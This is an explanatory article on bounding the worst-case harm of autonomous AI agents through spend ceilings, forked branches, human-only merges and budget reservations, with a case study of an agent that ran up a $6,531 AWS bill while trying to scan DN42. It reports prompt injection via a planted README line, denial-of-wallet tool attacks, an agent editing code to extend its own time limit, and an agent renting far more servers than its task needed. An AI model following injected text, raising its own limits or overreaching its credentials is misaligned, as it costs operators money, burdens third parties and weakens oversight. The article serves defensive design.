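# Bounding the worst-case harm of an autonomous agent: spend ceilings, isolated branches and human merge

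## What a run can do, and how to bound the worst one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools that connect it to systems such as a web browser, a command line, a payment service or a code repository. Some agents find faults in software, write fixes and propose them to the maintainers, and some also pay for services while they work. Often nobody watches them, so anyone who starts one has reason to ask first how much harm it could do before a person has to step in.

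A worst-case bound is a limit on harm that holds whatever the agent does, given stated assumptions. The idea predates language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job needs. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies even when nobody suspects the program of malice.

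### From a copy of the code to a merge

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes an agent's operation as a loop. The model plans, selects a tool, uses it, takes in the result and starts again, until it meets its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. A run is everything an agent does from when it starts until it stops or a human must act.

Many steps in a run only read data, but a write action changes something outside the agent, such as by making a payment or posting a public comment. The write actions an agent can take depend on its credentials, which are the tokens or keys that let whoever holds them act on an account. A payment service that receives a valid token has no access to the reasoning behind the request. Read permissions also matter, because an agent can disclose whatever it has read.

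Most write actions by an agent that works on software affect a repository, which stores a project's files and the history of changes to them. A commit is one recorded set of changes, and pushing a commit sends it to the hosted copy of the repository. GitHub is a widely used host. Its *About pull requests* describes how code is accepted, starting with a branch or a fork, followed by commits, a pull request, a review and the merge.

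A branch is a separate line of changes inside a repository. A fork is a separate copy of the repository, under another account, that its owner can change without affecting the original. According to GitHub's *Forks*, a fork has its own settings and permissions but stays connected to the original. To push a branch, the agent needs a credential with write access to the original repository, whereas to work in a fork of a public project, it needs write access only to the fork.

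When the changes are ready, the agent opens a pull request, which asks the project to review them and accept them into the original. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* describes a pull request as a comparison between the branch that holds the changes and the base branch, usually called main, that would receive them. Opening a pull request doesn't alter any files on the main branch, but it does give other people changes to review, and it can start programs.

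Those programs are continuous integration (CI) workflows, which run automatically on events such as a new pull request and typically build and test the software. GitHub runs them on a fresh virtual machine or on a server that the project supplies. Projects keep their workflows as files in the repository, so a pull request can propose changes to them. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* explains that a project can require a maintainer with write access to approve runs triggered by a fork's pull request, and that the maintainer should check changes to workflow files most carefully. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, runs wait for approval in a similar way when a workflow opens a pull request with the token that GitHub issues to it. If no approval is required, code from a pull request can run before anyone has read it.

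Merging adds the proposed changes to the original code. According to an older edition of GitHub's *Merging a pull request*, anyone with push access to the repository can merge, and by default they can do so at any time unless the changes conflict with the base branch. GitHub also lets a project require reviews or passing checks first. An agent with push access to the original can therefore merge its own proposal unless a rule prevents it, so a merge gate, the rule that only a human may merge what the agent proposes, must be enforced technically. The operator can withhold push access, which is easy when the agent works in a fork, or the project can set rules that the agent's credential cannot change. The gate matters most in projects where a workflow sends merged code straight to production, because the merge is then the last human decision before the change reaches users.

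### The worst case and the expected case

Finding a worst-case bound means assuming that the agent takes the most harmful sequence of actions its credentials permit, then looking for whatever would stop it.

An agent might carry out such a sequence by mistake. The AI Scientist, an experimental agent that conducts machine-learning research, once wrote code that relaunched its own program, and the number of running processes grew until people intervened. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) quote the developers' account of the episode in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

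The cause might also be prompt injection, in which someone places text in what an agent reads so that the agent takes it as an instruction. In Dehghantanha's example, a user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to the project's introductory file telling AI systems to download and run a program, and the assistant reads the file and does so. Lastly, a model might pursue aims that its operator never intended. Reid and colleagues judged in 2025 that most organisational risk came from unreliable models and much less from scheming ones, though they advised practitioners to follow the research on deception. An operator can set a worst-case bound without deciding which cause is most likely.

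This way of thinking comes from computer security. Böhme and Moore (2013), in *A Brief Introduction to Information Security*, separate safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns intentional malice. Average failure rates are often enough for dealing with accidents, but not with an adversary, who can anticipate any simple probabilistic rule and adapt to it. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, call a computer with ordinary faults Murphy's computer, and one that gives subtly wrong answers at the most inconvenient moment Satan's computer. Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, adds that the adversary can cause the worst failure repeatedly. An agent that reads web pages or public comments belongs with Satan's computer even if the model itself is harmless, because strangers write part of its input.

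A little notation makes the contrast with expected harm exact. Let *A* be the set of action sequences that the agent's credentials and limits permit, *h(a)* the harm that a sequence *a* does, and *p(a)* its probability. Then:

- expected harm = the sum of *p(a)* × *h(a)* over every sequence in *A*
- worst-case harm = the largest *h(a)* in *A*

Suppose one run in a thousand loses $5,000 and the others lose nothing. The expected loss is $5 a run and the worst case is $5,000. If an attacker learns which text triggers the loss and plants it where the agent will read it, the expected loss rises towards $5,000 a run, while the worst case stays the same.

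Expected harm is the right guide when an operator makes many runs, can absorb any single loss, and has seen a steady failure rate in past runs. It helps the operator decide whether an agent is worth its cost, or which of two models makes fewer expensive mistakes. The worst case is the better guide when one loss could be ruinous or permanent, when strangers can influence the input, or when nobody knows the failure rate. Reid and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that there was little data on real-world failures of agent systems. Incidents since then have shown more of what can go wrong, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many runs there were.

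Bounding an agent's worst-case harm yields an amount, and an operator may accept a worst case of a few dollars without expecting ever to pay it. This is a milder test than asking whether an agent can do any damage, which can seem to rule out every agent able to do useful work. Security engineers have sometimes reasoned in that stricter way, and Böhme and Moore describe a tradition in which a single weakness marks a system as absolutely insecure. Limits can also be too tight. Reid and colleagues warn that overly restrictive controls forfeit the benefits of an agent, while overly loose ones could permit a catastrophe. Operators can sensibly use the worst case to decide which arrangements are tolerable at all, then choose among those by expected harm.

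The bound also depends on knowing what *A* contains. An agent that finds a second key in a configuration file can do things its operator never listed. Dehghantanha classes privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains access they did not have directly, as an enabler of other attacks for much the same reason. An inventory of credentials has to include those the agent can reach but nobody meant to give it.

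### Four questions for each kind of write action

With the inventory in hand, the operator can take each kind of write action in turn and ask:

1. What is the largest single effect it can have?
2. How many times can it happen before a human must act?
3. What outside the model enforces the limit?
4. Can anyone undo the effect?

A single payment is easy to bound with a per-call ceiling, the most that one paid request may cost. A code change is harder to bound, because one line can do as much damage as a thousand. It is also easy to limit the wrong quantity. Anderson and Needham describe a prepaid electricity meter whose designers protected the value stored in each token but not the tariff code. People could therefore produce tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour, which kept a meter running almost forever. Similarly, a cap on an agent's first payment to a supplier doesn't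 limit later charges if that payment starts a subscription.

Small effects can also repeat. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that splits its orders into pieces of $9,999 to stay below an approval threshold. Each order complies, but the total is spent without approval. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that a single call may look harmless while the full sequence is unsafe. A limit on the size of each effect therefore needs a second limit on the total or the count, such as a weekly ceiling on the combined cost of all paid requests. Where effects add up, the total is at most the largest single effect multiplied by the number of repetitions. The harm from disclosure does not add up this way, because the first copy of a leaked password may do all of it.

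Per-run limits cap the harm from each run, but they don't cap the total if one run can start the next, because the number of runs is unlimited. A human-gated next step closes this gap by requiring a person to release the agent's next run or stage before it starts.

A limit holds only if the agent cannot change it. Böhme and Moore describe a computer as a stack of layers, with hardware at the bottom and applications near the top. Whoever controls a lower layer controls everything above it, while a secure lower layer is safe from the layers above. A spending limit should therefore be enforced in a layer below the agent, for instance in the payment service, and the agent should hold no credential that can raise it. The AI Scientist's time limit, by contrast, was in code the agent could edit. When its experiments exceeded the limit set by the researchers, it sometimes tried to edit the code to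 extend the limit instead of shortening the experiments.

Even a limit outside the agent can take effect too late, allowing overshoot, which is spending beyond the ceiling. A reservation guards against this by deducting the maximum cost of a call from the budget before the call goes out.

The model reads an instruction in its prompt, such as "do not spend more than $50 a week", as text like any other. The instruction may make overspending much less likely, but it does not remove any action the agent can take, so it is not a limit in this sense. In the notation above, it changes *p(a)* but not *A*, so it can reduce expected harm but not worst-case harm. Dehghantanha tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and finds that cleaning the input and marking data off from instructions help but are not yet reliable. Jing and colleagues also favour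 boundaries that the surrounding system enforces over those that exist only in the prompt.

Reid and colleagues compare this with the way organisations treat their staff. A skilled analyst may understand complex financial models, but only designated people can authorise large expenditures. The organisation restricts what the analyst can do without trying to control how the analyst thinks. They recommend equivalent controls for an agent: approval gates, restricted capabilities and a sandbox, which is a closed environment that limits what a program can access.

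Some effects of write actions are much easier to undo than others. A supplier may refund a payment. A project can reverse a merged change with another commit, although users who installed the faulty version in the meantime have already run it. Disclosure is the hardest case. Böhme and Moore call a breach of confidentiality virtually impossible to undo, because no mechanism can retrieve the information and ensure that the recipient no longer has it. An operator may not realise that a GitHub fork of a public repository is itself public, and that commits can remain accessible through connected repositories even after the owner deletes the fork. If an agent pushes a password to such a fork, the practical remedy is to change the password.

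### A list of harms instead of a total

Answering the four questions gives a list with separate entries for money, changed code, disclosed data, and people's time and reputation. Combining them into one total would require deciding how, say, a maintainer's lost evening compares with a customer's leaked address, and operators would decide very differently. The harms also fall on different people. The operator pays the bill, but the project's users run the changed code, and the reviewers who read a bad pull request may have no connection with the operator.

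A list is also more practical than a single total because each limit affects only some entries. A spend ceiling caps the loss from what Dehghantanha calls "Denial of Cash", an attack that runs up the victim's bills, but doesn't affect what the agent publishes. A merge gate keeps unreviewed changes out of the original code but doesn't stop the agent from exposing a secret in a public fork. In a single total, a large improvement in one entry could hide the lack of any improvement in another. The list shows the residual harm, which is the harm still possible once a limit is in force.

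Each entry is a ceiling on one kind of harm, and the entries may describe different runs, because the run that spends the most money may not be the one that discloses the most data. Some entries may have no figure. For example, if an agent can read a customer database and post to a public page, the disclosure entry can only describe the database.

### The example agent

Consider an agent that pays for calls to an outside service, writes code and proposes it to a project. Its operator has chosen these settings:

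| Matter | Setting |
|---|---|
| Per-call ceiling | $2 |
| Weekly ceiling | $50 |
| Paid calls at the same time | Four, each lasting at least two minutes |
| Record of spending | Ten minutes late |
| Write access to code | The agent's own fork only |
| Pull requests | At most three a run |
| Right to merge | None |
| Next run | Starts only when a human releases it |

Because spending is recorded late, the agent can spend more than its weekly ceiling. Finding its worst run means starting with an agent that has no limits, then adding the operator's limits one at a time, with an entry for each kind of harm at every step. The operator has set no rule about what the agent may read, which affects the disclosure entry.

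## An agent that spent $6,531 on cloud servers in a day

In May 2026 an agent with almost none of the example agent's limits tried to join and scan DN42, a computer network that volunteers run as a hobby. It rented cloud servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and ran up a bill of $6,531.30 in about a day. Lan Tian, a network engineer, described the incident in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), published four days after it began.

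### A request for help, then five large servers

DN42's members link their networks over private connections to experiment with the technology that runs the internet's backbone. Some practise there before they operate a real network. A newcomer can register by opening a pull request against a shared registry.

On 9 May an account called JertLinc3522 posted a public request on the site that hosts the DN42 registry. It said it was an AI agent whose user wanted it to join the network and index it. It asked an administrator to make the registry entries because its system instructions prevented it from writing code in git repositories. It added that the AWS key its user had supplied would expire the following week. Members pointed the agent to the registration guide and closed the request. When it answered that it could not write code without its user's explicit permission, someone told it to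 ask for permission. The agent then submitted a pull request.

The agent also built itself a scanning system on AWS. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* lists five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a network capacity of 22.5 gigabits per second. The agent added load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. The plan was to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case a server failed. The agent defined the whole system in a template that AWS uses to create resources, then applied the template repeatedly, which created duplicates. The community estimated that one small rented server at $5 a month could have done the job.

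The task set no sensible upper limit on hardware. Lan Tian's account includes a calculation of the time needed to scan fd00::/8, a block of 2^120 (about 1.3 × 10^36) private internet addresses. At a billion addresses a second, a full scan would take roughly 4 × 10^19 years, so an agent that took the job literally could always find a use for another server.

The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours. According to InfoQ, the operator noticed the spending only when AWS charged their card, and AWS later agreed to reduce the bill from $6,531 to $1,894. DN42's members had noticed the agent on the first morning and discussed it in their chat channel, but they couldn't switch off its servers.

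The request and the replies to it are the best-supported facts, because they were posted on DN42's own site, where other members could read them. The rule against writing code and the key's expiry date come from the agent's messages. The size of the bill and the reduction come only from the operator's own statements, since nobody else but AWS could see the account, and InfoQ quotes no confirmation from AWS. On the first day, one member doubted that an agent had written the request and thought the talk of deadlines and AWS sounded like a scam.

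### The agent's instructions and the agent's key

If the agent described its instructions accurately, its operator had considered its permissions but restricted the less dangerous action. A person would have had to accept any pull request to the DN42 registry, and one member was already joking about marking a pull request from this agent as needing consensus. The agent could rent servers without anyone's approval. InfoQ says its AWS credential had unrestricted rights to create resources and no spending limit.

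The rule on code was also an instruction to the model. The agent obeyed it if the operator gave permission before the pull request appeared, and broke it otherwise. The agent's account on the site could open the pull request with or without that permission. The rule also didn't cover the AWS template, because the agent sent that code to Amazon rather than to a git repository. The agent's opening message mentions a deadline but no budget.

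The only limit outside the model that the agent mentioned was the key's expiry, which was days away. The bill averaged $272 an hour, so a full week at that rate would have cost about $45,700. Expiry also only blocks new instructions to AWS, so servers that are already running keep costing money until someone shuts them down.

According to Lan Tian's chat logs, as InfoQ reports them, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent would probably have chosen a smaller server, but its worst case would have been no lower with the same key.

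### Why a billing alert does not bound a run

Cloud providers let customers set an alert for when spending passes a chosen amount, but the spending continues until somebody reads the alert and acts. An operator who has left an agent to work overnight may well not be reading messages.

The message can also come late. InfoQ and Magnus Eriksson, a former AWS employee it quotes, both say that the data in Cost Explorer, the tool where AWS customers see their costs, lags by up to 24 hours. AWS Budgets, which compares costs with the customer's threshold, uses the same data. An operator who had set an alert at $1 might have heard nothing until the agent had spent the whole $6,531.

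AWS Budgets can also respond automatically, for example by applying a policy that blocks further use. This response doesn't need a person, but it is still delayed until the billing data arrives. To bound the worst case, the operator has to assume the longest delay, and the entire DN42 run fits within a 24-hour delay.

Billing estimates can be wrong as well as late. TechSpot's *AWS billing goes haywire* (2026) describes how an error in AWS's estimates produced absurd bills in July 2026. One customer whose monthly bill had never exceeded two cents received an alert for $1.5 billion. AWS paused the estimates while it looked for the fault. An automatic shutdown tied to those estimates could have taken down working servers because of a false figure, and during the pause it would have had no new figures to act on. This is a fair argument against hard stops that depend on billing data, but a weaker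 one against limits that AWS checks before it creates a server, because those don't depend on an estimate of past spending.

AWS records activity on an account sooner than it updates the bill. Its CloudTrail service logs actions, and a server launch appears there within minutes, according to InfoQ. If a CloudTrail alert had reached the DN42 operator ten minutes after spending began, the cost would have been about $45 at the average rate. If the operator had slept through the alert for eight hours, it would have been nearly $2,200. Even with a fast alert, the bound depends on how long a person might take to respond, unless a program responds instead.

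Some newer AWS tools still leave that response to the customer. TechTarget's *AWS launches FinOps agent, expands Bedrock cost tracking* (2026) describes AWS's FinOps Agent, which investigates unusual costs and sends recommendations to engineers but does not change any infrastructure itself.

### A $14,000 bill from stolen keys

InfoQ pairs the DN42 case with another in which no agent made a mistake. A three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 in a single day. Attackers had stolen access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to AI models.

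Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who described the incident, blamed two defaults for the size of the loss. The keys gave full access to Bedrock, and every model was available because in 2025 AWS had removed the switch for enabling models individually. The agency had built a chatbot meant to use Haiku, a cheaper Claude model, and expected to pay less than $100.

Theft caused the agency's loss and poor judgement caused the DN42 agent's, but both credentials could spend thousands of dollars before the billing data caught up. The DN42 key could also have been stolen. The agent used it for an oversized version of its assigned job, but a thief would have had no job to finish and no reason to stop, so $6,531 is not an upper bound on the harm such a key could do.

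Other providers have the same gap. A developer at a small Mexican company reported charges of $82,314.44 in 48 hours on an account that usually spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models. The developer suspected a stolen key, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Google Cloud customers could set budget alerts, which only notify them. Customers of Google AI Studio, a separate product for developers, could set quotas on requests per minute or per day. These quotas enforce a limit on requests rather than dollars, so bounding the cost also requires a maximum price per request.

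AWS has announced something closer to a hard ceiling on spending for AI models. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, reports on Amazon Bedrock Gateway, which gives each user, group or application a dollar budget and checks it before a request reaches the model. This budget is aimed at the kind of loss the agency suffered, but it would not have helped the DN42 operator, whose money went on servers and related services.

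### Three limits applied to the DN42 bill

**A hard ceiling on spending** would have cut the bill most directly. At its average rate of spending, the DN42 agent would have reached a ceiling of $50, the weekly figure for the example agent, in 11 minutes. It may have taken longer, because the agent probably spent more slowly before it had made so many copies of its system. If spending had stopped immediately at the ceiling, the operator would have lost $50, less than 1% of the actual bill. But the operator could still have lost all $6,531 if the stop had relied on data a day old.

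A spending ceiling is also harder to enforce on servers than on single purchases. A paid request to a model ends, and its maximum cost can be known in advance. A server costs money for as long as it runs, so the provider can reserve its full cost only if someone has fixed how long it may run. When spending reaches the ceiling, the provider must also shut down running servers, because they would keep adding charges even if it refused new requests.

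AWS already lets an organisation **limit server size** through service control policies, which are rules that an account inside the organisation cannot override. Schmidt recommends using them to block expensive types of server, and says that an agent restricted to small servers "caps its own damage". InfoQ suggests giving each agent a separate account, so that a strict policy affects nothing else.

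A $5-a-month server costs about 17 cents a day. Five would have cost 83 cents, and a hundred copies of that group would have cost $83, so the limit would very likely have made this bill trivial. Schmidt's statement is still too strong as a worst-case bound, because the limit doesn't cap the number of servers, and the DN42 agent's particular mistake was to make copies. If each of its large servers cost $2 an hour, five would have cost $240 over the day. The bill was 27 times as much, so on that assumption most of the money went on duplicates, traffic and the other services.

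Traffic needs its own limit. Sending data at 20 gigabits per second for an hour uses 9,000 gigabytes. At an assumed price of five cents a gigabyte, that would cost $450, more than the hourly average for the whole bill. Strangers who deal with the agent may also raise this cost on purpose. Lan Tian's post has a section on wasting the agent's outgoing AWS traffic and another on trying "tarpits", which are traps that waste an automated visitor's time.

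**A limit on running time** would have reduced the bill roughly in proportion. At the average rate, two hours would have cost $544, or probably less if the agent began slowly. The limit must apply to the servers as well as the agent, because the servers keep running after the agent stops. A time limit is also weak without the other limits, because an agent with an unrestricted key could start hundreds of servers in its first few minutes.

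Together, limits on number, size and time do give a bound, even if nobody can read the bill until the next day:

- maximum server cost = greatest number of servers × highest price per hour × longest running time

Five servers running for at most two hours, at an assumed $2 an hour each, would cost up to $20, plus whatever the operator allows for traffic and other services. This bound holds only if the agent cannot use its key to change these limits.

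### What the volunteers paid

The first harm to DN42 was the time its members spent reading and answering the agent's request, and none of these limits would have prevented it. Posting the request took the agent almost no effort. The pull request then gave members more to deal with, and Lan Tian describes chaos in the chat channel. The agent also built a website with notes on how people in the channel behaved, which a person may reasonably dislike whatever it cost to host. But some members amused themselves with the agent, and Lan Tian filed the post under "Fun".

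The scan was a more serious worry. DN42's members generally tolerate scans, but Lan Tian explains that anyone running one is expected to announce it on the mailing list, let people opt out, and keep to a reasonable rate. Most DN42 machines are small rented servers, so traffic at anything near 20 gigabits per second could have overwhelmed them. A limit on server size would also have reduced that danger, but an agent on a $5 server can still scan without announcing it or respecting opt-outs.

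InfoQ reports that the community banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people may take part. The rule also shuts out better-behaved agents, such as one that had submitted a correct registration about two months earlier.

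## Why a spend ceiling lets through more than its stated amount

An agent can overspend even when a program enforces its ceiling. The program may be using outdated spending figures, or may check them only after sending the call that exceeds the limit.

### A catalogue of 63 incidents

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents in which AI agents ran over budget, each based on a user's report of a reproducible overrun. The reports come from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects, many of them frameworks for building agents. Khan chose GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars that either offered a budget option or had an issue about overspending. A search for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway" gave 167 candidates, of which Khan kept 110, including the 63 incidents. Most of the other 47 are requests for budget features, or admissions by maintainers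 that such a feature was missing or broken.

The most common cause, in 27 of the 110 entries, was a retry loop, in which an agent keeps repeating a step that fails. In another 22, the main problem was that users couldn't see what they were spending. Prompts that kept growing caused 13, and storage caused another 13. In 12, the framework had no working budget limit, and in 11, an agent handed work to several others at once. The remaining 12 involved settings that the software ignored, or images and other media.

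These counts are rough. Two people classified the entries independently and agreed only moderately on the causes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.84 for a simpler set of labels, such as "fixed bug" and "feature request". But those labels don't match Khan's division into confirmed incidents and other entries, so the figure of 63 depends partly on one author's judgement.

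One user reported the largest loss in the catalogue, about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because of a loop in how it condensed long conversations. Both sums are well below the DN42 bill, but neither is an upper limit, since many people never report their losses.

The catalogue also can't show how often agents overspend. Khan looked for projects with signs of overspending, had no count of successful runs, and could not include closed products such as Cursor. Khan found no case where someone stopped an overrun before a user paid, but people rarely file complaints when they haven't lost money. A second search covered 20 popular agent projects chosen without regard to budget problems, and 12 of them had possible cases. Only one person classified these cases, but they suggest that the problem extends beyond the original sample.

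### From $50 to $98

The possible overshoot follows from the way a ceiling works. Suppose a program admits paid calls as long as recorded spending is below a ceiling *C*. At the moment when it admits the last call:

- Recorded spending is still below *C*, or the program would have refused.
- The record leaves out charges from the last *d* minutes. If spending runs at no more than *r* a minute, those charges come to at most *r* × *d*.
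- Up to *n* calls are still in progress, including the new one. If each can cost no more than *c*, they add at most *n* × *c*.

The program admits nothing after that, so:

- total spending < *C* + *r* × *d* + *n* × *c*

The example agent runs four calls at once, each costing up to $2 and lasting at least two minutes, so it spends at most $4 a minute. With a $50 ceiling and a ten-minute delay, its total spend stays below $50 + $40 + $8 = $98, nearly twice the stated ceiling.

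Most of the overshoot comes from the delay in the records. If they arrived one minute late, the bound would fall to $62. Allowing only one call at a time would also lower it to $62, because the agent could then spend only $1 a minute. If the records arrived a day late, like the DN42 operator's, the bound would rise to $5,818.

The operator could also lower the ceiling to allow for the overshoot. With the existing delay, keeping total spending below $50 would require a ceiling of $2, because a fast agent could spend another $48 before the record was updated. That ceiling would stop even a slow, careful agent after a few cheap calls.

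Khan's experiments show the same effect on a small scale. Khan ran an agent in a retry loop with a two-cent budget and tested five existing limits. The agent overspent under all five in each of 30 runs. Two limits tracked dollars but checked the total only after each call returned, so they let through one call too many. The other three limited the number of steps, not the cost. In a related test, step limits let spending reach almost 14 times the budget. The 30 runs were nearly identical because the model's randomness was turned off, so they show how each limit fails but can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

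### Ceilings that reset on a fixed day

The $98 bound applies to each week separately. Suppose the total resets to zero at midnight on Sunday, and the program counts each charge in the week the agent incurred it. A run that starts about 25 minutes before midnight can spend almost $98 before the reset and almost $98 after it. That is about $196 in 49 minutes, without exceeding the bound in either week.

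A rolling window removes this second allowance. Before each call, the program adds up the charges from the previous seven days, including any from before midnight, so spending stays below $98 in every seven-day period. But an agent that reaches its ceiling may have to wait up to a week before it can continue.

A run that lasts longer than a week can still spend more than $98 in total, because it regains allowance as old charges drop out of the window. If runs can last that long, each one also needs its own ceiling.

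### A per-call ceiling and the number of calls

Without the weekly ceiling, the example agent's $2 per-call ceiling would not limit its total spending. At $4 a minute, the agent could spend $5,760 a day, or $40,320 a week, while keeping every call within the $2 ceiling. Adding a limit of 25 calls would cap the total at $50. A limit on the number of calls would not bound spending by itself either, because the price of a call can vary enormously.

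Providers usually charge for AI models by the token, a short piece of text. An agent's program commonly resends the earlier conversation to the model with each call, so later calls cost more. In one of Khan's cases, a single call used as many as two million tokens.

An attacker can exploit this to run up a victim's bill (a "denial-of-wallet" attack). *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that needs no stolen key, only control of a tool the agent already has permission to use. When the agent calls the tool, it returns a long but plausible answer that suggests another call. The agent's program keeps the answer, and the victim pays for the model to process it again on every later model call.

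If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each answer adds *T*, then *N* calls use this many input tokens:

- *N* × *P* + (*N* × (*N* − 1) / 2) × *T*

When *P* and *T* are both 1,000 tokens, ten calls use 55,000 tokens and a hundred calls use 5,050,000, about 92 times as many.

Zhang and colleagues tested six forms of the attack, along with ordinary sessions for comparison, in 243 runs on six families of models. At worst, the input over a whole session was 14,293 times the input of its first call, partly because the attack sessions began with a request of only two to ten tokens. Among the 69 attack sessions with a listed price, the most expensive cost $3.40 and 51 cost more than $0.10, while no ordinary session cost more than $0.025. But the researchers had capped both turns and spending, so such an attack could cost more than $3.40. They also withheld their code and data because of the risk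 of misuse, which makes the results harder to check.

One of their defences stops a session once its cost passes $0.10. It blocks later calls but not the one that crosses the limit, so the highest cost in traces they designed to get around the defences was $0.105. The extra $0.005 is the *n* × *c* part of the overshoot, with one call in progress.

A tight ceiling also stops useful work. With a fixed limit of $0.10, an agent using a Mistral model completed 13 of 24 legitimate tasks. It completed 22 when the limit could rise to $0.13 and then $0.16 after a separate program had verified its progress. Neither the model nor a malicious tool could raise the limit just by claiming progress. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of checking progress from the effect of a higher maximum. An operator calculating the worst case has to use the $0.16 maximum.

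### Reserving the money before the call

A reservation removes the overshoot at its source. Suppose the example agent has $5 left and its next call could cost up to $2. The program that controls its budget then works through six steps:

1. **Estimate** the maximum cost from the length of the input, the longest output allowed and the provider's prices. Here it is $2.
2. **Deduct** the $2, which leaves $3.
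3. **Refuse** the call if the deduction doesn't fit. With only $1.50 left, the program would never send it.
4. **Send** the call.
5. **Settle** the account when the provider reports the actual cost, say $0.60.
6. **Refund** the other $1.40, which brings the balance to $4.40.

The program has to check the balance and deduct the money as a single operation, so that two calls cannot both use the same $2. With four simultaneous calls, it deducts $8 before any of them starts. If the provider's figures arrive ten minutes late, only the refunds are delayed. Both extra terms disappear from the formula, and total spending can't exceed $50.

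Khan's version never overspent in 160 test runs, this time with varying amounts of randomness. Khan wrote it in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject code that copies a budget or spends it twice. For a single agent, however, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates worked equally well, so the improvement came from reserving the money, not from Rust.

Reservations also tie up money. Khan's default method set aside four to six times the actual cost, so an agent near its ceiling could be refused a call it had enough budget left to make. Asking the provider to count the tokens first gave a much closer estimate but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

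If a program crashes after sending a call but before settling it, it may also be unable to determine whether the provider did the work. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running agents that saves each reservation before sending the call. After a crash, the system releases the reservation only if the call definitely never started. If the call may have gone out and there is no better measurement, it charges the full reserved amount. A timeout doesn't count as proof that nothing happened. The system applies this method to tokens and other resources but doesn't track money, so an operator would still have to convert its limits into prices.

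### When the guarantee fails

Khan states the guarantee as a mathematical result about a simplified model of the program. Let *a* be the actual cost of a call and *m* the amount that remains deducted for it after any refund. If *a* is never more than *m*, and the program never deducts more than the ceiling in total, then:

- sum of all *a* ≤ sum of all *m* ≤ *C*

The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on several assumptions about the estimate and the provider.

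**The estimate must be high enough.** Khan estimates the number of tokens from the length of the text, which is an imperfect guide. For Anthropic's models, Khan found that complicated tool descriptions could use 1.88 times as many tokens as their length suggested. The safety margin of 2 barely covered this. A provider can also change how it counts tokens, or add text after receiving the request. If the estimate is too low, the program admits calls that exceed the remaining budget. A Python simulation with a cruder estimate overspent for this reason.

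**The guarantee assumes that the provider respects the limit on output.** According to Khan, reasoning models break this assumption because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the ordinary output limit doesn't cover. The hidden text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. Khan therefore excludes these models from the guarantee and recommends using the provider's own limit on reasoning first. This is a serious restriction for anyone who wants an agent to work through difficult problems.

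**The provider must report charges accurately.** If a call costs $1.50 and the provider reports $0.60, the program refunds money that the agent has already spent. The same error can occur without deliberate cheating if software loses or misreads the figure. Khan cites four reports of missing or incorrect usage data in Pydantic AI, an agent framework.

Khan simulated the effect of this error in 1,000 sessions at each level of under-reporting. With truthful reports, no session exceeded its budget. When the provider reported half the true cost, 666 sessions did, and the average overrun was 14%. When it reported a fifth, every session overspent, by an average of 138%. Correcting the records against the true bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23%, although 593 sessions still went over.

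A simpler protection is to give no refunds. The program then never uses the reported charge, so a false report cannot increase what the agent may spend. But the example agent would get only 25 calls from its $50 if each could cost $2, even if most cost a few cents. An operator who cares more about the bound than about the amount of work might accept fewer calls.

A spend ceiling holds only if prices stay the same during a run. If the provider raises them, every earlier cost estimate is too low, even if the maximum number of tokens is fixed.

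### Several agents and one budget

An agent may hand parts of its work to sub-agents. If they all check the same balance before any of them records its spending, each may find that there is enough money for its own part.

Khan tested this with three sub-agents and a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Every call cost 23 units. Without reservations, in all 30 trials, all three sub-agents read the budget as untouched and together spent 69 units. Khan then added reservations of 31 units and a lock that let only one sub-agent change the balance at a time. Only one sub-agent could then make its call, because a second reservation would have brought the total to 62, and none of the 30 trials overspent.

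The parent agent can instead give each sub-agent a separate share of the budget. This avoids the race for a common balance but can leave money unused. When Khan's 60 units were split three ways, each sub-agent got 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so none of them could work. With a budget of 100, each got 33 and all finished, again spending 69 in total.

Splitting a budget only works if each share is subtracted from the parent's budget when the sub-agent receives it. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes an agent-control library that follows this rule, but version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. If a parent with $50 gave a sub-agent −$20, subtracting the negative number would leave the parent with $70. That version also let runs continue after they had used up a dollar budget. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4. Code that enforces a ceiling needs testing with absurd inputs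 as well as reasonable ones, especially if a model can choose the amounts.

Microsoft found a related fault in TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of agent runs. Two agents running as separate programs were meant to share a budget of $2, but each kept its own count of spending, so together they could spend $4. The system had passed all its tests. Microsoft moved the count into a shared record and made the second agent check whether its next call could exceed the remaining budget.

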